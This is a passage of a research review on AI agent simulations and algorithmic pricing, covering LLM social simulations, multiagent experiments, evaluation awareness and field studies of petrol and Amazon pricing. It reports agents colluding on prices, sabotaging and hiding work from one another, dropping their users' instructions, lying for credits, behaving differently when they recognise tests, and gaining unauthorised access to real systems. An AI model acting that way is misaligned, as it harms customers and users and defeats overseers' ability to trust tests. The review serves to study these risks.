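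Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, add that much of what people do depends on rules and institutions rather than on conversation. The same population can behave differently under another voting rule, or on a website that ranks posts differently. A simulation in which agents only exchange messages leaves out these rules and institutions, and its results may depend instead on who speaks first or what each agent knows at the start. Li and Tao also criticise researchers for presenting a few selected transcripts without showing how much the outcome varies between runs.

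Simulated groups also seem to get along too well. Vijjini, Mysore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks*, simulated teams of three to nine members in 96 settings, using three kinds of simulation software. The members mostly made suggestions, shared information and agreed with each other. Disagreement and tension were rare in all three. A manager who used such a team to predict friction in a real office would probably underestimate it.

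Hullman and colleagues describe work in which Cui and colleagues compared language models' results with those of 156 published studies from psychology and management. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people. A model with both rates would report an effect about as often when the human study had found none as when it had found one, so its report would provide almost no evidence that the effect occurs in people.

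Hullman and colleagues therefore prefer statistical calibration, which uses a small human sample to correct a large simulated one. Suppose 60% of 10,000 simulated shoppers accept a price rise. Among 400 real shoppers, 45% accept it, but the model predicts 55% for them. The model's prediction is 10 points too high for the real shoppers, so the simulated 60% is corrected to 50%. This works only if the real shoppers come from the population being studied.

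### A group average that hides its members

A June 2026 paper, *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, compares language models with people in a game that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues had earlier run with human players. Each round, every player in a network chooses whether to cooperate with all their neighbours or defect against all of them. Two cooperating neighbours earn 7 each. A defector earns 10 from a cooperating neighbour, who gets nothing, and two defectors both get nothing.

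The researchers first ran nine open-weight models on a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each. Cooperation varied widely between models. A version of Llama 4 came closest to the human average, and the researchers used it for the rest of the study. They then added an irregular network of 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each, and control versions in which the neighbours changed every round. The table gives the average share of rounds in which a player cooperated, with the standard deviation across players in brackets.

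| Network | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 0.368 (0.170) | 0.291 (0.069) |
| Irregular, fixed neighbours | 0.405 (0.158) | 0.314 (0.148) |
| Lattice, changing neighbours | 0.292 (0.209) | 0.238 (0.047) |
| Irregular, changing neighbours | 0.322 (0.209) | 0.361 (0.089) |

In both the simulated and the human groups, cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off. But the match is looser than the paper's title suggests. On the fixed networks, the model cooperated over 20% less than people did, even though the researchers had picked it for its closeness to the human average.

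The individual players differed much more. Some people cooperated most of the time and others hardly ever, while the simulated players on the lattice were nearly alike. If 625 identical players each cooperated at random 29.1% of the time, chance alone would give their cooperation rates a standard deviation of about 0.064 after 50 rounds, which is close to the model's 0.069. The spread on the fixed irregular network was close to the human one, but this may be because players with 2 neighbours and players with 16 face different situations. The model also responded differently from people to its neighbours' latest choices. Replacing a fifth of the players with ones that chose at random made some of the fluctuations more lifelike but did not correct this difference in responses.

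The simulation also got the direction of an effect wrong, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to predict what a change will do. The table shows that on the irregular network, people cooperated less when their neighbours kept changing, but the simulated players cooperated more.

### Agents that make the same choice

Near-identical behaviour is a defect in agents meant to simulate a population of people, but it may be an accurate finding in a study of AI systems. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published on 13 August 2026, describes several experiments with groups of agents running on the company's Claude models. In one, 18 of 30 agents that started a programming project at the same time gave their separate lines of work the same name. In another, agents sharing a system that could process only a limited number of jobs flooded it with requests.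 In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than the agents in these experiments, since they will have different histories and come from different companies. The experiments are therefore most relevant to a firm that runs many copies of one model with similar instructions.

The study also includes a pricing experiment in which three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them 10 wholesale, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", much as the GPT-4 sellers did in Fish and colleagues' market. Anthropic then removed all direct communication, but the agents could still see a public board of listings, and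 they matched each other's prices to the penny.

Anthropic counts this matching as collusion, but strong competition also produces identical prices when sellers offer the same product at the same cost. Four sellers can match to the penny at 10.01 or at 15, so a reader would need the price level and a competitive benchmark to tell collusion from competition. Anthropic gives neither, and it doesn't say how many runs it made. The experiment with the private channel is better evidence, because the agents wrote their agreement down. Lee's markets provide better evidence on whether a public price list is enough for collusion.

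### Facts that stay with one agent

Another of Anthropic's experiments tested whether groups can pool scattered information. Four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted for one. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts that, combined across the group, favoured the better one. Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model.

Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of episodes. Groups running on the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, well below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time, so the agents could judge the evidence but failed to pool it, a mistake human groups also make.

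With 400 episodes, chance explains very little of the gap between models. Whether the problem carries over to deployed agents depends on how a firm divides information among them. It largely disappears if every agent can read the same files, but it should persist where one agent handles the customer's emails, another the accounts and a third the contract, and none can open the others' records.

Model generation mattered in a larger shared project too. Anthropic had teams of up to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of code changes, most of which never made it into the game. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview largely avoided this, but only because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got their changes accepted. Giving the agents set roles or a chief executive made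 little difference, and all the games were bad.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

In one experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of one model the task of rewriting the same program on a shared machine, each in a different new programming language. The tasks conflicted, but the copies had no information about one another. Anthropic watched for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

All the models quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own. Some hid what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups: force, where one agent shut the others out; passivity, where all but one gave up; truce, where all agreed to a resolution; and no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or without a settlement.

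The 98% figure is precise for this set-up, since 120 episodes put the underlying rate between about 94% and almost 100%. But it measures only how the conflicts ended. In some Mythos 5 episodes, one agent won by force, then undid this and made peace. If a company's system had been down for an hour before the peace, the company would still have suffered the damage. A truce could also leave some users without what they had asked for. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language ran fastest, and the losers dropped their own users' instructions.

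Anthropic did not vary the agents' ignorance of each other or their broad permissions, so these runs don't show how much each contributed to the conflict. The incompatible tasks made some kind of clash unavoidable. Ignorance probably made it hostile, because each agent saw its work disappear without explanation. In many of the episodes that ended peacefully, the agents worked out that the others were following different instructions. Permissions limited what a hostile agent could do, since an agent that cannot change the others' access cannot win by shutting them out.

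But neither factor explains the difference between models, because all of them faced the same conditions. Mythos 5 agents also started uninformed and with broad permissions, yet they nearly always reached a truce.

Four versions of the experiment would separate the effects of information and permissions. Half the agents would learn at the start that two others were working on the same machine. Within both the informed and uninformed groups, half would be unable to change the other agents' access. If the information alone prevented most of the sabotage, firms could prevent most of it by adding a sentence to their agents' instructions. If only the restricted permissions helped, firms that give agents full control of shared machines would remain at risk even if they told the agents about each other.

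Anthropic writes that an observation from real use inspired the experiment, so such conflicts do seem to occur outside the laboratory. Forecasting how often they occur would first require knowing how many firms give contradictory orders to several agents on one machine and then leave them alone for hours. Many of the agents that reached a truce asked for a human to step in, and in an ordinary workplace someone might have answered.

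### Five worlds run by different models

Yetman's *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (November 2026) described simulated worlds in which some AI agents built a stable society and others burned things down. Fortune (2026) had covered the same runs in May. Both accounts originate with the company Emergence AI, whose researchers describe the design in a technical paper, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026).

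Each of the five worlds had ten agents and ran for 15 days. The agents filled the same ten roles in every world and had over 120 tools. They could vote on new rules, and they died if their energy, which ran down over time, reached zero. The worlds differed only in the model that ran the agents. Four worlds each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four. The crime counts below cover punches, thefts and arson, and come from Emergence AI's web page, *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

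| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within about four days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, all dead within seven days | 2 |
| Mixture | 3 | 352 |

Yetman takes the results as a sign that commercial models might ignore other limits, such as rules on pornographic material. The agents' instructions make this doubtful. Their prompt described physical violence as criminal, but it also listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to "assert social dominance" and so restore an agent's level of influence. The description of the arson tool reserved it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". One role was to manufacture conflict, and another included advice to take what you can. Akkil and colleagues included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas. An office assistant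 has no such tools or role, so the number of crimes is very weak evidence of how one would behave.

The differences between models are more informative, because all the agents faced the same temptations. However, Akkil and colleagues publish figures for only one run of each version, which are the figures in the table. They ran every version several times and report that the general pattern held while the numbers varied, but they make no statistical claim about which model is best. They also used the companies' cheaper models. The crime count misses some kinds of misconduct. The Claude world had no crimes but the most confirmed lies, 18 cases in which an agent that still had credits told another it had none and begged for some. Its agents also voted in favour 98% of the time.

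The mixed world is the most relevant to deployment, since deployed agents will often meet agents from other companies. Grok agents committed crimes in 4.6% of their actions in a world of only Grok agents, but in only 0.4% in the mixed world. Claude agents committed no crimes among themselves, but committed three in 8,168 actions in the mixed world. Emergence AI concludes that safe agents can pick up bad habits from their neighbours.

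For Claude, the evidence is one agent, which committed all three crimes and whose role was to take risks that others avoid. The Grok result is stronger, but the three Grok agents in the mixed world had only three of the ten roles, which could explain part of the drop. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes that the paper lists for this world, while the third committed three, although its role was the one that called for conflict. The paper's total of 237 also differs from the 352 on the company's web page, perhaps because the totals come from different runs or ways of counting. Emergence AI could test how much neighbours matter by placing one agent of each model, in the same role, among nine agents of another model, and repeating this many times.

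### When a model recognises a test

All these results would be misleading if models acted differently once they noticed that a setting was artificial, and they often can notice. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records came from tests and which came from real use. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed model families.

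Li and colleagues point out that if a model recognizes that it is in a simulation, this can bias the result in either direction. The model may behave well because it infers that someone is checking, or badly because it infers that nothing real is at stake.

Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they think they are being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less likely to mention being tested. In some cases the model then misbehaved more. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes a similar result in tests for covert actions, where removing a model's reasoning about being tested could make such actions more common. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had so often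 remarked that it was being tested. Software developer Simon Willison quotes the company as saying that it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations.

Other models seem to behave much the same in the two kinds of setting. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues that compared how often 25 models complied with requests in each. The gap in compliance was larger than 1% for only five of them.

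In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to 35 fairly small open-weight models and varied only the description of the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests when no description was added, 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real, and 13.2% when they were told that a grader would assess the answer. So the models were more careful when the prompt suggested that their answer mattered, whether to the world or to a grader. In a separate test of one model, calling a task hypothetical lowered firm refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%, but most of the change was towards ambiguous answers, and compliance hardly rose.

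The direction of the bias therefore depends on how the sandbox looks. Emergence AI's town, with its energy levels and arson tool, looks like a game, so its crime counts are probably too high as a guide to real conduct. Opus 4.8's caution in the vending simulation may bias its results the other way. Anthropic's three-way conflict looked more like ordinary programming work, and one Mythos Preview agent worried that its plan could harm "real colleagues", which suggests it did not think the setting was a game.

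Bad behaviour still matters when a model calls its surroundings simulated, because it can do real harm. Anthropic later examined four incidents in which Claude models, during cybersecurity tests, gained unauthorised access to real outside systems because of a faulty set-up. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation while it did real harm. When Anthropic replayed the episode, the model continued despite clearer signs that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated copy of the incident, the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully about 30% of the time, always after stating that the setting was simulated. Anthropic is unsure what that 30% means for real use.

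A developer with access to real traffic can at least check how artificial a test appears. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts how often the model Beam mentions being tested, both in safety tests and in deployment. The two rates were similar except in one test, which tried to trick the model into breaking its rules. The report adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports this caution, finding that internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six models it examined.

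## Experiments with human participants and real goods

Some experiments replace one part of an artificial sandbox with something real. In two of them, economists replaced simulated sellers with people, and in the second, those people could also choose whether to use pricing software. In another, the AI company Anthropic gave its agents real belongings to trade on behalf of the owners.

### People and algorithms in the same market

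Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, built a market simple enough for people to learn in half an hour. Sixty simulated customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller if the price is 4 or less. Sellers tied for the lowest price share the customers. Production costs nothing, and sellers choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. The monopoly price is 4, and Werner uses 1 as the Nash price.

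The experiment took place online in 2021 with 313 people from a university's pool of volunteers, who earned €11.30 on average. They played three games, each against new opponents. After every round there was a 95% chance of another, which gives future profit the same weight as a discount factor of 0.95 does in a program. Some participants made no decisions and received an algorithm's profits, so that anyone who undercut the software took money from a real person.

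Werner trained Q-learning sellers against each other in the same market and chose the strategy that best combined high profits, resistance to exploitation and recovery after a price cut. The chosen strategy, a form of win-stay-lose-shift, charges 4 after a round in which everyone charged 4 or everyone charged 1, and otherwise charges 1. The program did not keep learning when it played against people.

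| Sellers | Average price paid by customers |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person, one algorithm | 2.61 |
| Two algorithms | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people, one algorithm | 1.32 |
| One person, two algorithms | 2.48 |
| Three algorithms | 2.26 |

With two sellers, a single algorithm made no significant difference to the price, while two algorithms brought it almost to the monopoly level. With three sellers, a single algorithm seems to have lowered prices, although the evidence is weaker (p = 0.07, with only seven independent groups of players in each condition). The algorithm goes back to charging 4 only after all three sellers have charged 1 in the same round, and two people who could not talk to each other rarely managed to follow it back up.

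Some people also learned to exploit the algorithm. They charged 3 when it charged 4, dropped to 1 together with it in the next round, and then undercut it again. Against one algorithm, this earns 180 and 30 in alternate rounds, an average of 105, which is less than the 120 per round from always charging 4. Against two algorithms, it earns 180 and 20, an average of 100, while always charging 4 earns only 80. Werner estimates that 29% of people played this way in both kinds of market, so those facing one algorithm gave up money by doing it.

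### The price people would have charged

Simulations usually measure collusion from the Nash price. But if the software replaces a person, its effect on customers is the difference between its price and the one that person would have charged, and people also keep prices above the Nash level. In Werner's market they got better at it with practice. Pairs of people averaged 2.14 in their first game and 2.84 in their third, and groups of three went from 1.57 to 2.40. The estimated effect of switching entirely to algorithms therefore depends heavily on the comparison:

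| Algorithms' price compared with | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| The Nash price | +2.97 | +1.26 |
| People in their first game | +1.83 | +0.69 |
| People in their third game | +1.13 | −0.14 |

With two sellers, the algorithms' effect on prices is less than half as large when the benchmark is experienced people instead of the Nash price, and with three sellers it disappears. Werner found the same pattern when people played six games instead of three, but with so few groups, the comparison could miss a moderate difference between three algorithms and three experienced people.

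The two retailers in the earlier example need a baseline of this kind. If their managers have watched each other's prices for years, today's prices may already include some tacit collusion, which would leave software less room to raise them. But a manager with thousands of products may hardly look at most of them, whereas a laboratory participant gives one product full attention. Software could then raise prices on products that nobody was pricing strategically before. A forecaster should start from the retailers' current margins, which already reflect any tacit collusion or inattention, and estimate how much software could raise them.

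It is also unsettled whether algorithms are better than people at keeping prices high. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared the two in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of game as den Boer and colleagues' two-price market, using 12 combinations of four discount factors and three rewards for cooperating. When Q-learning programs used learning settings from Calvano and colleagues, people cooperated more than the programs in all 12 combinations, and significantly more in eight. The gap was widest at a discount factor of 0.75 and the middle reward, where people cooperated about 60% of the time and the programs 0.35%. When the researchers had the programs explore at random far more, the programs cooperated more than people, by two to four percentage points, in the two combinations with the highest discount factor and the middle or highest reward.

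This may partly explain why Werner's pairs of algorithms did so well. Their exploration faded so slowly that they would still have priced at random 37% of the time after 100 million periods, which is about 190 years of repricing every minute. Exploration cannot be the whole explanation, because Werner reports similar results for pairs with other settings. A shop would have to train such an algorithm before using it, and Werner's algorithms trained in an exact copy of the market they would enter. In the experiment, people replaced the rivals the algorithms had trained against, but demand and costs stayed the same.

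The settings matter more with three sellers. Only 1% of the programs learned always to charge the Nash price at the settings Werner chose, compared with 53% across all the settings tried. The average of 2.26 for three algorithms therefore applies to a firm that has tuned its software well.

### Whether people use the algorithm

Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, let participants choose whether to use an algorithm, whereas Werner had decided which sellers used one. They ran five games with 300 people, using the two-seller market and the same win-stay-lose-shift program. A hundred participants always set their own prices. Another hundred could hand their pricing to the program at the start of each game, but could not intervene until the game ended. The rest could ask the program for price recommendations and override them.

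The researchers told participants that the program was designed to maximise their long-run profit, showed them how much it had earned in Werner's experiment, and let them practise against it. On average, participants chose the program 53% of the time when the choice was binding and 82% of the time when they could override it. Across individual games, adoption ranged from 45% to 86%, and it declined with experience in both groups.

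In the first game, binding delegation raised the average price to 3.16, compared with 2.52 among people who had no program. By the fifth game, access to the program had made the market more competitive, even though the program colludes perfectly with a copy of itself. People without a program had learned to keep prices at 3.12, while the average was about 2.72 with binding delegation and 2.22 with recommendations.

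Under binding delegation, the monopoly price was certain only if both sellers handed over their pricing. After the first game, both did so in about a quarter of markets, and only one did in about half. In 44 of 127 markets where only one seller delegated, Normann and colleagues found the other seller using the undercutting cycle from Werner's experiment. A seller using the cycle earns a little less than under steady cooperation, but the program's owner loses far more, earning about 21 per round where the rival used the cycle and 90 where it did not. The researchers conclude that these participants cared more about beating their opponent than about their own profit. A manager with a market-share target might behave similarly, but one judged on profit has less reason to.

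Recommendations failed for a different reason, which is that participants often didn't follow them. After a price cut, the program recommends a price of 1 until both sellers have charged 1 in the same round, and then recommends 4 again. Participants charged more than the recommended 1 between 32% and 43% of the time, depending on the game. They may have been trying to get prices back up, but each attempt delayed the return to 4. They also often undercut the recommended price of 4. The language-model pricing experiments had no manager who could override the model's prices, so they may overstate how long high prices would last in a firm that has one.

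A forecast should account for adoption, because a simulation of two pricing programs assumes that both firms use them and don't override them. If two retailers each have a 50% chance of adopting and decide independently, there is only a 25% chance that both adopt. Their decisions may well not be independent, since a retailer that sees its rival profit from new software has a reason to buy it too. In the experiment, though, adopters often saw a rival who hadn't adopted do better. Participants increasingly declined to hand over pricing, even though doing so was more profitable on average whatever the rival did.

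Firms might stick with software for longer than these participants did. A shop that has paid for a pricing system and dismissed its pricing staff cannot return to human pricing as easily as a participant starting a new game in the laboratory. The stakes were also low, at about €19 per person.

### Agents that trade real belongings

The appropriate benchmark is different when an agent bargains for its owner. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining between firms and suppliers, tests whether agents advance their owners' interests rather than whether they bargain like people. It does this by comparing their results with those of an ideal negotiator in economic theory. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) compares a stronger model with a weaker one. It does not include an ideal negotiator, and it has no human baseline because nobody ran the same market with the owners haggling for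 themselves.

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude in interviews of under ten minutes which of their belongings they wanted to sell, what they wanted to buy, and at what prices. Each employee then got an agent with a $100 budget. For a week, the agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat software without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

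Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, including the one that led to real exchanges, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The comparison between models therefore comes from deals that nobody carried out. That probably had little effect on how the agents haggled, since they had no contact with their owners in any run.

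Participants completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. Comparing sales of the same item across runs, Anthropic estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. Some gaps were much larger. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold it for $65 in another run. The averages could overstate Opus's advantage in haggling if it was also better at picking trading partners.

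The participants hardly noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku deals. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. The sample is too small to rule out a real preference, since the true share who favour Opus could be anywhere from about 40% to almost 80%. The median price was $12, so participants also had little reason to look closely. Someone whose agent overpaid by 12% for a car would be much more likely to compare prices and find out, so this result may not transfer to large purchases.

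Instructions mattered less than the model. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices, and aggressive buyers saved nothing. This evidence is weak because participants chose their own instructions, and those who wanted a tough agent may have differed in other ways. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up in which employees at six offices exchanged books through their agents, is a better test because the company re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again made more difference to how well an agent negotiated. In Fish and colleagues' pricing experiments, by contrast, two sentences in the prompt changed prices considerably.

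The book exchange also measured how well agents knew their owners' preferences. After a five-minute chat, an agent shown two books picked the one its owner preferred 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation and found that most of the market's shortcomings came from missing information about the owners rather than from poor trading. An agent with access to someone's past purchases might do much better.

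Project Deal is better evidence about small trades between acquaintances than about commerce between firms. The participants were volunteers from one AI company who would go on seeing each other at work, and one asked to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler". The experiment lasted a week, which is too short for owners to replace an agent that does badly or for traders to learn whom to avoid. All the agents were Claude models, so the experiment cannot show how Claude would fare against another company's agent, or against one built to mislead it. It also provides very little evidence about collusion, because most of the goods were one-off personal belongings, such as a used snowboard, whose sellers had few competitors to collude with. Nearly half of the participants (46%) said they would pay for such a service, but employees of an AI company are probably keener on the idea than most people.

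## Observations of pricing software and AI agents in use

Researchers who study a real market usually see the prices but not the program that set them. They cannot rerun the market with a different rival, force a seller to cut its price for a day, or decide when firms buy software. But the customers, costs and competitors are real, so most of the differences between simulation and actual use disappear.

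### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines pricing software at German petrol stations. The stations must report every price change to a government database within a minute, and apps show the prices to drivers. Rivals can see them too, so their software can detect a price cut almost at once. According to trade publications, pricing software based on machine learning became widely available to German stations in 2017.

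There is no public list of the fuel stations that bought the pricing software, so the researchers inferred adoption from pricing behaviour. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary of the version that the journal accepted, describes four markers: how many times a day a station changed its prices, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each marker, the researchers found the week in which a station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of those weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the sharp changes came in the summer of 2017.

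The breaks were moderate in size. In an earlier version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) report that stations with a break in the number of price changes went from six changes a day to nine, and stations with a break in response time cut it from 64 minutes to 54. A new manager could have the same effect at one station, but thousands of stations are unlikely to have changed managers in the summer when the software arrived.

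Adopters were also in denser areas and faced more competitors than other stations before they adopted. When the researchers compared margins with and without adoption, allowing for fixed differences between stations, they found almost no effect. The published result therefore depends on an instrumental variable, which makes adoption more likely but has no other influence on a station's margin. The researchers used the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted, because headquarters often subsidise new technology. In the 2021 version, an increase of 10 percentage points in that share made a station about 6.5 points more likely to adopt.

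This instrument would give a misleading estimate if a brand changed something else at the same time. For example, if headquarters bought the software as part of a wider plan to raise margins, the software's estimated effect would include the effects of the rest of the plan. As a check, the researchers instead used the quality of local broadband as the instrument, because the software needs broadband and headquarters do not control its quality. The estimated effect on the average station was similar but somewhat larger.

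### How much margins rose

In the accepted version, adoption raised a station's margin by about 15% on average. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only where every station adopted, by almost 40% compared with markets where none did.

These figures changed between versions of the study. Assad and three coauthors reported the lowest figures in their 2020 working paper, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), an AI safety report, still quotes those.

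| Version | Average adopter's margin | Small market, some stations adopt | Small market, all stations adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 working paper | +9% | No change | +28% |
| January 2021 version | +9% | No significant change | +38% |
| Accepted by the journal | About +15% | No rise | Almost +40% |

The first two versions define a small market as a postcode area with two stations, and the accepted version also includes areas with three. The 2021 version uses only three markers of adoption, and the researchers later dropped one of them, the average size of price changes.

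A station's margin is only a small part of what a driver pays. In the 2021 version, margins in two-station markets rose by 3.2 cents per litre from about 8.4 cents (38%), while pump prices rose by 4 cents from €1.35 (3%). The price rise adds €2 to the cost of a 50-litre tank. A forecaster who used the percentage rise in margins to predict the rise in prices would overstate it by a factor of more than ten.

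The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range of about 0.8 to 5.6 cents, or roughly 10% to 66% of the margin. Only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station markets ended the period with two adopters.

Assad and colleagues also compared stations that had competitors in their postcode area with stations that had none. Better demand forecasting should raise margins in both groups, whereas weaker competition can raise them only for stations with competitors. Margins rose by 0.9 cents for stations with competitors and by a statistically insignificant 0.3 cents for the others. The 95% range for the second estimate is about −0.7 to 1.3 cents, so the effect could be the same in both groups. The comparison between one adopter and two is better evidence that competition changed.

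### Signs of learned retaliation

Some features of the German data match the simulations. Margins rose only where competing stations both used the software, as one would expect if both sellers have to learn to keep prices high. The rise also took time, with margins 0.6 cents higher in the first six months after both stations had adopted, 1.2 cents higher in the next six and 3.9 cents higher after that. Only the last figure is significant at the 5% level, so the researchers date the rise to about a year after adoption, but the estimates look more like a gradual climb than a sudden jump.

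Assad and colleagues compare this delay with the slow convergence of Calvano and colleagues' sellers. But at nine price changes a day, a station would take more than 120 years to make as many price changes as the quickest of those sessions, and about six years to reach the point at which Hettich's deep Q-networks began to raise profits. If the German programs learned to collude on their own, they did so with far less live experience than the simulated ones. Training on past data, which suppliers advertise, could explain that. The delay might also have a cause other than learning, such as station owners giving the software more freedom as they came to trust it.

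The best evidence about strategy comes from how stations reacted to each other. After both stations had adopted pricing software, the probability that one answered the other's price cut with its own within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, with no similar change for price rises. Before adoption, the station that was usually more expensive undercut the other on about 10% of days, and this practically stopped after both adopted. A station has little reason to cut its price if it expects its rival to match every cut within minutes.

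This retaliation is simpler than in the simulations, where the rival cut its price and both sellers then raised their prices back up together over several periods. A fixed instruction to match the cheapest competitor would produce the German pattern without any learning. Shell had introduced a price-matching guarantee for loyalty-card holders in 2015, but the main results hold when the researchers exclude Shell stations and markets with a Shell station.

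Two other explanations fit the evidence less well. Margins rose, whereas if the programs had failed to learn to compete, margins should have been high at first and then perhaps fallen as the programs improved. Margins also did not increase where only one of the two stations had software, which they should have done if a difference in repricing speed had raised prices.

The researchers do not know which program any station used. The Danish company a2i told them that it had never been active in Germany, although a German trade magazine had said its software was available there. The published description of a2i's program does not mention the random experimentation that Q-learning depends on. Two neighbouring stations might also have bought from the same supplier, which could then have coordinated their prices. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the software,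 because the remedy would depend on whether neighbours use the same program.

*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) uses data that the German study lacked on which algorithm each Swedish station used, and when, between 2021 and 2023. Only a handful of stations used AI. They changed prices much more often after adopting it, and their margins were somewhat lower on average, though they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. Most of the pricing software in Sweden followed fixed rules. In two-station markets, algorithms responded to price cuts faster than people did.

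A handful of stations cannot overturn the German result, especially if few of them faced a rival that also used AI. But the Swedish data make fast retaliation weaker evidence that software has learned to collude on its own, because software that follows fixed rules also reacts quickly.

### Repricing rules on Amazon

Amazon's third-party sellers often set prices with repricing tools, which follow a rule the seller selects. A typical rule slightly undercuts the cheapest serious competitor until the price reaches the seller's minimum. Undercutting pays because Amazon usually gives the most prominent place on the product page to one of the cheapest offers.

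Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* finds that when sellers began to use pricing software, they lowered their own prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%. The first effect of automation was therefore the opposite of the price increases in the simulations.

Suppliers of the tools then added "resetting" rules, which regularly raise the price in the hope that competitors will follow. Suppose two sellers undercut each other by a cent at a time, down to a minimum of $12. Their prices soon end up near $12. If one seller instead jumps back to $20 whenever the price reaches $15, the other's rule raises its own price to $19.99, and the two step down together again. The average price is now about $17.50, even though the second seller has not changed its rule and neither program has learned anything.

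In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, Musolff finds that adopting a resetting rule eventually raised both competitors' prices and market prices by 11.4%. A 9.67% fall followed by an 11.4% rise would leave prices almost where they started. The two figures come from different sets of products, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that customers' early gains from repricing tools may not last. Musolff's model implies that the average price over a cycle would be the monopoly price. Cycles were still relatively rare, even among products where at least one seller used a repricing tool.

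An owner who wants higher prices can therefore get them by ticking a box. The settings that the software offers may matter more to a forecaster than its ability to learn. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an extreme case from 2011, when two simple bots on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook for $24 million, though the sellers presumably made no extra profit.

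### Sellers that reprice at different speeds

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found that some online retailers have technology that lets them change prices more often than others and respond automatically to rivals. In their model, simple algorithms of this kind can raise prices in a competitive equilibrium. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, treat these higher prices as a distinct harm to consumers because they can arise without an agreement or tacit collusion.

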